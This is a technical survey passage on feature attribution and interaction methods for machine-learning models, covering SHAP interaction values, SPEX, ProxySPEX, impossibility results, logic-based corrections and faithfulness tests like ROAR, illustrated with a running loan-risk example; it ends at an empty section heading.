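SHAP and Integrated Gradients return one number per feature, whichever path or baseline an analyst chooses, and these numbers cannot show how features interact. The loan applicant's shares of 35 points for the missed payment and 25 for the high debt would be the same under the formula 10 + 35a + 25b, which has no interaction. A loan officer might expect from these shares that clearing her debt would lower her risk by 25 points. This is true under the formula, but in the bank's real model her risk falls by 40 points, from 70 to 30 percent.

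A list of shares can even hide that a word matters at all. Suppose a model rates the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as 1, for positive, and gives the same rating if "never" and "fails" are both missing but −1 if only one of them is. Whichever word is added first lowers the score by 2, and the other raises it by 2. Each word therefore has a Shapley value of 0, although deleting either one alone would reverse the rating.

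### Measuring an interaction

The interaction between two features i and j is what remains of their joint effect after we subtract the effect of each one alone:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

For the missed payment and the debt, this quantity is 70 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 30, with or without the recent move. In larger models the result depends on which other features are in S, so we need a rule for averaging over S. To compute the Shapley interaction index, we treat the pair as a single player, put the players in random order, and let S be the features that come before the pair. The index is the average of the quantity over all such orders.

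Lundberg and colleagues used this index in 2018 to define SHAP interaction values, which form a table with a row and a column for every feature. Each pair's interaction appears twice in the table, with half of the total in each place. The diagonal holds the main effects, which are the SHAP values minus the other entries in the same row. For the loan applicant, with the no-problems baseline, the table is:

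| | Missed payment | High debt | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| High debt | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Recent move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows add up to her SHAP values of 35, 25 and 0. For the formula 10 + 35a + 25b, the diagonal would be 35, 25 and 0 and every other entry would be zero, so the table distinguishes the two models. Separating out the interactions can also make a confusing plot clearer. In one of Lundberg and colleagues' examples, the effect of systolic blood pressure depended strongly on age. After they separated out the interactions, the main effects of blood pressure lay close to a single curve.

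Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) proposed a different rule in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. The analyst first chooses the largest group size to report. If that size is two, each single feature gets the effect it has when added to the empty coalition. Each pair gets its average interaction over random orders of the features, measured in each order with only the features that come before both already present. For the loan applicant, this gives 20 for the missed payment, 10 for the debt and 30 for the pair.

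The two rules agree for any model whose interactions involve at most two features. They differ if, for example, the bank adds 12 points for applicants who have all three problems, which raises this applicant's risk to 82 percent:

| | a | b | c | a and b | a and c | b and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP interaction values (both halves) | 18 | 8 | −2 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 20 | 10 | 0 | 34 | 4 | 4 |

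Both rows add up to 72, the new difference from the baseline. But the Shapley interaction index adds 6 points to each of the three pairs, a total of 18 points for an effect of 12, so the main effects have to shrink. The recent move gets −2, although on its own it doesn't change the risk. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise this older index for this kind of inflation, and *Faith-Shap* (2022) also notes that the index's values do not satisfy efficiency once they cover groups of features.

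SHAP interaction values can also miss interactions entirely. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least two of three problems, and an applicant has all three. SHAP interaction values give each problem 1/3 and each pair 0, as if the effects added up. The newer Shapley-Taylor index gives each problem 0 and each pair 1/3, which fits the bank's rule better because no problem alone leads to a refusal. However, it measures single features only at the baseline, so its main effects depend even more on the choice of baseline than Shapley values do.

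### Too many groups to list

For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues compute SHAP interaction values by running TreeSHAP with each feature fixed as present and then as absent. This multiplies the running time by roughly the number of features, which is often practical. For other models, the exact Shapley-Taylor formula requires evaluating every subset of the features. The output also becomes unmanageable, since a 500-word film review contains 124,750 pairs of words, 20.7 million groups of three and about 255 billion groups of five.

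For a network that rates film reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues avoided this problem by using Integrated Gradients to pick out a few influential words and then calculating only the interactions among them. In a review with the phrase "won't be disappointed", the negation accounted for 78 percent of the total change in the score. In another review, "crisp" had a stronger effect because it followed an opening "A", which had almost no effect of its own. But a shortlist can leave out important words. In the invented example above, "never" and "fails" both have a share of zero, so a shortlist based on Shapley values would omit the pair that determines the rating.

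### Choosing the unit and hiding it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An analyst can attribute its output to tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. Smaller units give more detail but need more queries, and a fragment of a word may mean little to a reader. Larger units hide how their parts contribute and interact. If we merged the loan applicant's missed payment and debt into one feature called "financial problems", that feature would get all 60 points and the explanation would no longer show the interaction.

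The analyst then has to decide what input the model receives when a unit is absent. A common choice is to mask the unit, which means replacing it with a placeholder. Masking a word can change the meaning of a sentence as well as the amount of information it gives the model. Without "never", the example sentence becomes "Her acting … fails to impress", which is a negative review. The drop in the score therefore reflects both the loss of the word and the new meaning of the sentence. When an estimator masks half the words in a paragraph, the result is usually text that no one would write.

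Chen and Guo replace phrases with neutral wording instead. They prove that if a phrase never scores lower than its replacement, whatever the rest of the sentence contains, its single-baseline Shapley value can't be negative. This helps with a word like "strong" in a company report, but not with "fails", whose effect reverses when "never" comes before it.

Because words can't change gradually, analysts apply Integrated Gradients (IG) to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, usually with the all-zero baseline. IG gives a share to each number in a token's embedding, and these shares sum to the token's share. Completeness still holds, but the points along the path are scaled-down embeddings that generally don't correspond to any word. Chen and Guo note that embeddings may not preserve the relations between words, such as "strong" being more positive than "weak".

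Many networks also add special tokens that aren't part of the text, such as one at the start that collects information for classification. Cui and Fan (2026) point out in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* that IG attributes part of the output to this token. That share is hard to redistribute to the rest of the input because, after the first layer, the token already contains information from elsewhere. An analyst can make the share zero by giving the token the same embedding in the baseline as in the input, but the baseline is then no longer all zeros.

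### Turning an answer into a number

A chatbot's answer is text, so unlike a classifier's output, it must be converted to a number before we can attribute it to parts of the prompt. The usual solution is to keep the original answer fixed and measure how likely the model would be to produce it from a masked prompt. The model gives each token of the answer a probability based on the masked prompt and the answer tokens before it, and we average the logarithms of these probabilities. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses this average, the negative log-perplexity, as the value function.

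Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 given the full prompt. The average log probability is −0.34. If masking one sentence of the prompt lowers the probabilities to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the average falls to −1.34, so the sentence adds 1 to the average when the rest of the prompt is present. An analyst can repeat this for other combinations of masked sentences and calculate Shapley values or interactions from the results.

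This score falls when a masked prompt makes the model give the same answer in different words, so some researchers compare the meaning of the new and old answers instead. For a long answer, the score also averages over all the claims, even though each may depend on a different part of the prompt. An analyst could score each sentence separately, but the explanation would be longer.

The analyst can also explain why the model gave one answer instead of another by attributing the difference between their scores to the input words. Chen and Guo note that, for single-baseline Shapley values, a word's share of the difference between two class probabilities equals its share of the first probability minus its share of the second.

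Outsiders can send prompts to a closed commercial model but can't compute its gradients, so they have to use methods that change the input and observe the output. These methods are harder to apply if the company doesn't release token probabilities. A model's explanation of its own answer is another output that needs explaining, so it can't replace these methods.

### SPEX

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, finds interactions in long texts without checking every group of words. It writes the model's output as a Fourier transform, a sum with one term for each possible group of features. For the loan model, leaving out the recent move, the sum is

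risk = 32.5 ± 17.5 ± 12.5 ± 7.5

The first sign is plus if the applicant has missed a payment and minus if she hasn't. The second works the same way for high debt. The third is plus if she has both problems or neither, and minus if she has only one. An applicant with both problems gets 32.5 + 17.5 + 12.5 + 7.5 = 70 percent.

A text of n words has 2ⁿ such terms, but SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero and the large ones involving only a few words. It chooses its masks so that the terms fall into a few hundred bins, each containing the sum of many terms. Because large terms are rare, a bin often contains only one large term. To identify that term's words, SPEX repeats the queries with further sets of words switched on or off. Each switch reverses the term's sign if it affects an odd number of the term's words. The sequence of signs identifies the words even if some signs are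 wrong, in the same way that an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX then subtracts the term from the other bins that contain it and searches again.

Kang and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to predict the model's output for 10,000 new random masks of each text. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP's questions require reasoning such as counting or sorting facts in a passage.

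| Task and unit | Units per text | Model calls per text | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews, words | 256–511 | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, words | 256–511 | 35,000–39,000 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

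SPEX scores highest in every row, but its lead over LIME shrinks from 0.26 on short reviews to 0.12 on the longest ones, and is only 0.05 on DROP. More than half of the variation on DROP remains unexplained. The question-answering prompts also required the shortest possible answers, so the results show little about long answers.

The negative scores for SHAP show that its values are a poor guide to what a language model would do with half of a long text missing. They don't mean that the Shapley values were wrong. Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the fully masked one, whereas the scores come from texts with about half the words masked at random. Even in the loan model, the SHAP explanation has an R² of 0.78, compared with 0.89 for the best additive formula.

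At one call per second, 39,000 calls would take almost 11 hours, although an analyst can run them in parallel. SPEX saves no calls on very short texts. For a text of 14 words, it would use about 21,500 calls, which is more than the 16,384 possible masks.

### A trolley problem without a dilemma

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model from 2024. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever could only cause physical strain. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 percent of the time. Their value function was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False".

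SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative shares. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle rather than the altered one, though a reader could have guessed this without any attribution.

For Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller open model, SPEX gave negative effects to many words in the final sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". This was surprising, since the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. The researchers tested the result by deleting the sentence, and the model's accuracy rose from 11.8 to 20.8 percent. This confirmed that the sentence lowered accuracy, though the model still got most answers wrong without it.

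### ProxySPEX and later work

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses another regularity to reduce the number of calls to the model. When a group of words has a large Fourier term, the smaller groups formed by leaving out one word usually have large terms too. In a list of the groups with the largest terms for film reviews and image captions, more than 80 percent of these smaller groups were also on the list.

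Boosted trees are good at learning this kind of structure because each branch adds one feature at a time. ProxySPEX queries the language model with random masks and fits boosted trees to the results. The trees are also a black box, but a computer can convert them into a list of interactions by calculating their Fourier terms exactly. ProxySPEX keeps the largest terms, and about 200 are usually enough.

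ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the model calls. For a text of 256 words, Butler and colleagues used between 4,096 and 16,384 calls. Across four datasets, with up to 512 features per input, ProxySPEX's explanations were about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than those of an additive model. The speedup was smaller than the reduction in calls, about threefold for a small sentiment model and fivefold for a model that matches images with captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

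Butler and colleagues confirmed on artificial functions that the trees do poorly when a large interaction has no smaller ones among the same features. An analyst can detect this failure by checking the explanation on new masks. Making 200 interactions readable is harder, and the papers on both methods list this as an unsolved problem.

In 2026, Fumagalli and colleagues used ProxySPEX inside their OddSHAP estimator to choose which interactions to include. They also showed that the even part of a value function, which consists of the Fourier terms for groups with an even number of features, has no effect on Shapley values. This explains why the two loan formulas have the same Shapley values. In the loan model, the single-feature terms of 17.5 and 12.5 determine the shares of 35 and 25, and the pair's term of 7.5 has no effect. The formula 10 + 35a + 25b has the same single-feature terms and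 differs only in its average and in the pair's term, which is zero. So although OddSHAP gives more accurate shares, they still don't reveal the pair's interaction. The text model in Fumagalli and colleagues' main comparison had only 14 features, so the results don't show how well OddSHAP works on long prompts.

### The computation in between

All these methods measure how the output changes with the input. Butler and colleagues describe their question as "what combinations of inputs matter?" and leave the question of how the model computes its answer to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal parts. We couldn't tell from even a perfect list of interactions how the model computes its answer, because two networks that always give the same output have the same interactions, even if they compute the loan formula in different ways.

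The same tools can be applied to parts of the network instead of parts of the prompt. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as features; these heads move information between tokens. They switched off 5,000 random combinations of heads and measured the model's accuracy on American history questions. They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep, and the reduced model answered new questions more accurately than one reduced with an additive method. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in the later layers. The experiment identifies heads that matter together, but learning what information they pass on would require looking inside them.

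## What an attribution does and does not say about the model

The loan applicant's missed payment has a share of 35 points, but a clean payment record would lower her predicted risk by 50 points, from 70 to 20 percent. People who read attributions often run together three questions with different answers:

| Question | Answer for the missed payment |
|---|---|
| How much of the gap between her risk and the baseline goes to it? | 35 of the 60 points |
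| What would the model predict if this input alone changed? | 20 percent, which is 50 points lower |
| Would she be less likely to default if she had paid on time? | Unknown from the model alone |

A refused applicant usually wants to know what she could change to get the loan, which researchers call recourse. Her share of 35 points doesn't tell her this. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) also distinguishes questions about changes from attribution. Its method divides the difference between a person's actual input and a chosen alternative.

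### Guessing a model's behaviour from its attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines how much a person can learn about such changes from attributions alone. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her credit score. She has to decide between these two hypotheses using the attributions, without seeing the model.

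Two numbers measure how well she does. Specificity is her chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is her chance of rejecting it when it is false. If she ignores the attributions and rejects the hypothesis 30 percent of the time, her specificity is 70 percent and her sensitivity is 30 percent. When she guesses like this, the two add up to 100 percent whatever rate she picks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with SHAP or Integrated Gradients (IG), no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

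The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a condition called linearity. If a model adds up one-feature curves, linearity requires each feature's share to depend only on its own curve. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and that part of the baseline data lies outside the range of changes she is considering. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models includes models that behave in any given way near her input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks built from ReLUs can do this if they are large enough.

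Three hypothetical models illustrate the proof. Each computes a score from income alone, interpolating linearly between the points in the table. The applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is an income of zero.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| $45,000 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| $50,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $55,000 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Share of income | 50 | 50 | −30 |

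With only one feature, completeness requires that feature's share to equal the score at $50,000 minus the score at zero. Income therefore has the same share, 50, in models A and B, although an extra $5,000 would raise her score by 10 points in A and lower it by 10 in B. Suppose that seeing a share of 50 leads her to reject "more income helps" with probability h. She is then right about A with probability 1 − h and about B with probability h. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she guessed. In model C, income's share is negative, even though C behaves exactly like A near her income.

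The general proof does the same for any two behaviours. It fixes what the model does near the input, then adjusts the slope of a line further away until the average output over the baseline produces the desired share. For several features, it adds together one such curve per feature. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022), Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved a narrower result about inputs close to a decision boundary, where the best direction of change switches. The new theorem applies to any input that meets its assumptions.

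A gradient would distinguish models A and B, because their slopes at $50,000 have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether an output is sensitive to a feature, for small enough changes. SHAP and IG can fail to show this even for such small changes, because their shares also depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline. But a gradient predicts the effect of larger changes poorly, as the saturation example showed.

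### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem is about the worst case. It requires a reading of the attributions to work for every model in a rich class, and a trained credit model may be very different from model B. If the bank has built its model so that the score never falls as income rises, the applicant knows without any attribution that a higher income will not lower the score.

However, the sign of a share can also mislead on average, even for very simple models. Take f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and x has mean 0 and x² has mean 0.75 in the baseline data. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. The share is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4. The signs therefore disagree when a is between 0.5 and 4, which is the case for about 31 percent of these models. Bilodeau and colleagues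 prove that the rate is at least a quarter for a wider family of similar models.

The researchers also tested real networks. On each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained predictions for 20 test examples. Five datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and wine, and three contained small images. The researchers moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the output. One task was recourse, which meant determining whether raising a feature gives a higher average output than lowering it. The other was to identify features to which the output is unusually sensitive, as one might when checking whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark.

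SHAP and IG came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, all the methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are simple enough for the slope at one point to describe a wider area around it. The version of LIME they used samples small random changes around the example, so it too measures local behaviour. Their image test is less informative about SHAP, because they approximated its values by blocking out groups of pixels but scored them on individual pixels.

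Part of the failure on the recourse task comes from the test's rule, which predicts that raising a feature helps if the feature's share is above some threshold. For a linear model, income's SHAP share is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's income and the average. If she earns less than average, the share is negative even though more income would help, so a threshold of zero would imply that she should earn less. Dividing the share by that difference would recover the coefficient.

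This may also explain why IG did better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that used averages. No feature value is below its minimum, so with that baseline, each attribution has the same sign as the average slope.

So the experiments count against a common way of reading SHAP and IG, but the shares themselves may still be correct. Both methods were designed to account for the difference from a baseline, and the applicant's score is 50 points above the baseline in both A and B. The theorem covers only the marginal version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but say it would need a different proof.

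### Querying the model directly

For anyone who can run the model, a simpler way to find out what a change would do is to make it and look at the output. For the loan applicant, the output would be 30 percent without the debt and 20 percent without the missed payment. If the bank refuses everyone above 25 percent, only removing the missed payment would get her the loan.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this approach can come with a guarantee. To check whether an output is sensitive to a feature, an analyst tries random values of the feature within the chosen range and reports any change in the output. This method never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and its chance of missing a real one shrinks with every query. The guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, since otherwise the samples could miss a narrow spike.

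The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Suppose the analyst wants a 90 percent chance of detecting an output change of more than 1 percent when inputs move by up to 5 percent, and the model's output changes no faster than its inputs. By the paper's formula, about five queries are enough for one feature, but roughly 20,000 are needed for ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark.

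To query the model, the analyst must also specify in advance which features may change and by how much. A bank or an auditor can do this, but a refused applicant can't run the model, so the bank would have to report the results to her.

### Relevant features with a share of zero

A feature can have a share near zero because its effects cancel out, as they did for "never" and "fails" in the film review. Readers often take such a share to mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a 2021 paper on cancer trials by Liu, Rizzo and colleagues, which concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's survival results.

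Since 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva have used such cases to make a broader objection. They call a feature irrelevant, as in the guarantor example, if no minimal rule that guarantees the prediction includes it. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* argues that a sound measure of importance should at least give irrelevant features a score of zero.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the objection with a model of two yes/no features:

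| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Keeping x₁ at 1 guarantees that output whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. To compute SHAP values, they assume that all four inputs are equally common. The next table shows each coalition's average output and the corrected value they propose, which is 1 if fixing the coalition's features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise.

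| Features fixed | Average output | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.75 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.25 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of x₁** | 0 | 1 |
| **Share of x₂** | 0.25 | 0 |

In the SHAP calculation, x₁ raises the average by 0.25 if it joins first and lowers it by 0.25 if it joins second, so its share is zero. The irrelevant feature, x₂, gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average. Using (0, 0) as a single baseline doesn't help much, since x₂ still gets the larger share, 1 compared with 0.5 for x₁.

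These numbers still correctly account for the difference from the average. Someone who knows only that x₂ is 1 should expect an output of 1.25 instead of 0.75. The numbers also don't violate the dummy axiom, because x₂ does change the output when x₁ is 0, and the axiom doesn't imply that a feature with a share of zero has no effect. The example is a strong objection to using SHAP values to rank features by their role in securing the prediction.

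*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé et al., 2024) reports that the same problem affects arbitrarily many yes/no classifiers, as well as models with smooth numerical outputs. In the table above, changing the two outputs for x₁ = 0 can make the irrelevant feature's share arbitrarily large. These results show that the problem can occur in many kinds of model, but not how often it occurs in models trained on real data.

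The 2026 paper also quotes a defence of SHAP based on discoveries published in leading journals and the 2017 paper's more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity", and want researchers to reassess the main conclusions they have drawn from SHAP. Citations are weak evidence of rigor. Confirmed discoveries would be better evidence that SHAP can suggest good leads, but they wouldn't show that its rankings are right.

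### What the corrected scores measure

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), by the same researchers, introduces the corrected value function and proves that it gives a share of zero to irrelevant features, and only those. The correction keeps Shapley's rule for dividing credit and changes only the game to which the rule is applied. In the loan example, the bank refuses the applicant because her risk is above 25 percent. Her missed payment alone guarantees refusal, since her risk would be 30 percent even with low debt. The missed payment therefore gets a share of 1 and the debt gets 0, which agrees with the direct queries.

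But the corrected scores ignore the size of an effect. If we explain the exact risk of 70 percent instead of the refusal, only the missed payment and the debt together guarantee it, so each gets one half, even though the missed payment adds more to the risk. For a numerical output, the analyst also has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. If changes of up to 45 points don't count, the missed payment gets the full share again, because it keeps the risk at 30 percent or more. A set of features that preserves the prediction in 99 percent of cases also gets the same value as one that never does.

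Computing the corrected scores exactly is NP-hard for some circuits whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. The researchers' software, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks only whether any case in a sample contradicts the guarantee. If no other case in the sample shares an applicant's exact income, her income alone would seem to guarantee her result. Sparse data distorted conditional SHAP values in a similar way.

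Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. They report essentially no correlation, which seems too sweeping. The average overlap was 0.21 or less on six datasets and zero on a set of handwritten digits, but it was 0.84 on one dataset and 0.70 on another. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) found overlaps of only 0.10 and 0.13 between SHAP and a similar logic-based score on two further datasets. Low overlap shows that the choice of question affects the ranking, but it can't show which ranking is more useful.

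### From the model to the world

Even a perfect explanation of a model may be wrong about the data, because the model may be wrong. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42 percent of the papers, explanations of a model were clearly treated as facts about the data, and another 15 percent used ambiguous wording. Typical conclusions were that a feature had a positive effect on the outcome or mattered more than another. Papers from top journals were no better, making up 73 percent of the sample and 76 percent of the papers with the clear error.

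Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications to see how often such conclusions would be right. They set the approval rule as a weighted sum of ten features plus noise, so they knew each feature's true effect. A neural network trained on this data predicted approvals with 86 percent accuracy. For one approved applicant, a married man with no late payments, SHAP ranked late payments first, although credit score had the largest weight in the true rule. It also gave marriage a negative share, but marriage raised the chance of approval.

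The baseline partly explains the wrong ranking. Applicants had between 0 and 24 late payments, with an average of 12, so a record with none is far from average and can receive a large attribution even if each late payment matters little. But the baseline doesn't explain the wrong sign for marriage. Half the applicants were unmarried, so exact marginal SHAP values for the true rule would have been positive for a married man. The error must have come from the network, which had learned a somewhat different rule, or from how the SHAP values were estimated.

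On 100 test applicants, SHAP did worse than LIME at finding the signs of the true effects, their order and the most important features. Much of this gap probably has the same cause as the problem in the recourse experiments, since a SHAP value changes sign when the feature is below its average, while a slope stays the same. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average brought the results closer to the true effects. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also showed promise. This makes sense because, as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues, equally accurate models can rank correlated features in opposite orders. Neither remedy fully solved the problem.

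An association that is real in the data may not be causal. Suppose losing a job leads people both to miss payments and to default. A model can then predict defaults well from missed payments, and its attributions can describe both the model and the records correctly. If the applicant persuades the bank to delete the missed payment from her file, the model's estimate falls from 70 to 20 percent, but she still has no job and is as likely to default as before. The causal value functions described earlier can account for this only if the analyst already knows what causes what.

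Ragodos and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses about the data, and other methods to test them. For example, if missed payments rank high in importance, a bank could offer payment reminders to a random half of its borrowers and compare how many in each half default.

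## Tests of faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A trial of payment reminders would show whether missed payments matter in the real world, but not whether an attribution had described the bank's model correctly. Faithfulness is hard to test because there is usually no correct answer to compare with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, note that anyone who already had the answer would not need an attribution method.

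Even knowing the whole model isn't enough to determine a single correct attribution. In the one-line loan formula, the missed payment's share is 35, 17.5 or 9 points depending on how we fill in absent features, and each figure is correct for its own rule. Most tests therefore check something a good attribution should imply, such as a large change in the output when we remove the top-ranked features. Others check stability, or whether an explanation stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed for training.

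### Deleting the top-ranked features

In a deletion test, an analyst overwrites the features with the largest attributions, reruns the model and tracks its score. For a photograph, the analyst usually paints the top-ranked pixels black or grey. A faster fall in the score indicates a better ranking. The test needs no extra training, and researchers still use it to compare new methods, as Kim and colleagues did for Spectral IG in 2026.

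Which explanation scores better can depend on what the analyst substitutes for a deleted feature. The table shows the loan applicant's predicted risk as we delete her two problems one after the other. In the first row, we set deleted features to zero. In the second, we average the prediction over the values of the bank's past borrowers.

| Replacement | Missed payment deleted first | High debt deleted first | Order with the faster fall |
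|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 70, 20, 10 | 70, 30, 10 | missed payment first |
| Past borrowers' values | 70, 45, 28 | 70, 38, 28 | high debt first |

On the first version of the test, the single-baseline shares of 35 and 25, which rank the missed payment first, score better. On the second, the marginal shares of 17.5 and 24.5, which rank the debt first, score better. Each attribution scores better on the version that uses its own baseline, so the test can't show which baseline was right.

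Deletion also creates the unnatural inputs that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect of such inputs on ResNet-50, an image classifier that labels 76.7 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the useful information was still there, so the original network must have failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures. A steep fall in accuracy after deletion is therefore weak evidence that a method found the right pixels.

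### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid this problem. The analyst ranks the pixels of every training and test photograph by importance, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with an average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered photographs. If the new network does badly, the missing pixels probably carried information it needed. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting on three collections of photographs. For comparison, they included two rankings that ignore the model, one random and one from an edge detector.

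Integrated Gradients (IG) did worse than random pixels at every level, as did plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of a photograph. For each pixel, SmoothGrad-squared then takes the average square across the maps, and VarGrad takes the variance.

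The result is only limited evidence against IG. Squaring IG's attributions before ranking them raised their performance slightly above random. Squaring moves pixels with large negative attributions from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so part of the failure probably came from treating those pixels as unimportant. Hooker and colleagues also tested only a black baseline, with 25 steps along the path.

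ROAR has a more basic weakness, which "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" acknowledges: it tests explanations of one model by retraining another. Suppose we delete the missed payments from the bank's records and retrain. Every past borrower with high debt had also missed a payment, so the new model can rely on debt instead and still puts our applicant's risk at 70 percent. By ROAR's logic, her missed payment didn't matter, even though the original model's estimate drops to 20 percent without it.

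An experiment that Hooker and colleagues designed to justify retraining has the same problem. They generated 16 features, only four of which contained any information about the outcome, and tested a ranking that put the other 12 first. Without retraining, deleting features in this order quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held up until they began deleting the four informative features. They concluded that deletion without retraining had given a good score to a completely wrong ranking. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model almost certainly relied on the 12, so the ranking was less wrong about the model than about the data.

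A good ROAR score also doesn't require any knowledge of the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant of the test meant to reduce such side effects.

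The shape of the removed areas seems to explain this. Song and colleagues removed pixels from photographs of birds in two ways that don't depend on the model. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

| Part of the picture removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

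A network can often infer a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a large hole. ROAR therefore favours methods that produce smooth blobs over methods such as IG, whose maps are speckled, even if both are equally faithful. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raised the same suspicion. In its test on small photographs, removing pixels in the order ranked by IG or Deep SHAP didn't lower accuracy until 70 percent were gone, while several methods with smoother maps did much better. Smoothing one method's maps made it perform as well as the best. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels can also help the retrained network, since a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird.

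Cui and Fan reject tests that track how the output changes as features are removed. They would instead measure how far the attributions are from the quantity they should explain. If that quantity is the prediction minus the baseline prediction, the check is too easy to pass, because even absurd attributions can add up to the right total.

### Randomising the network's weights

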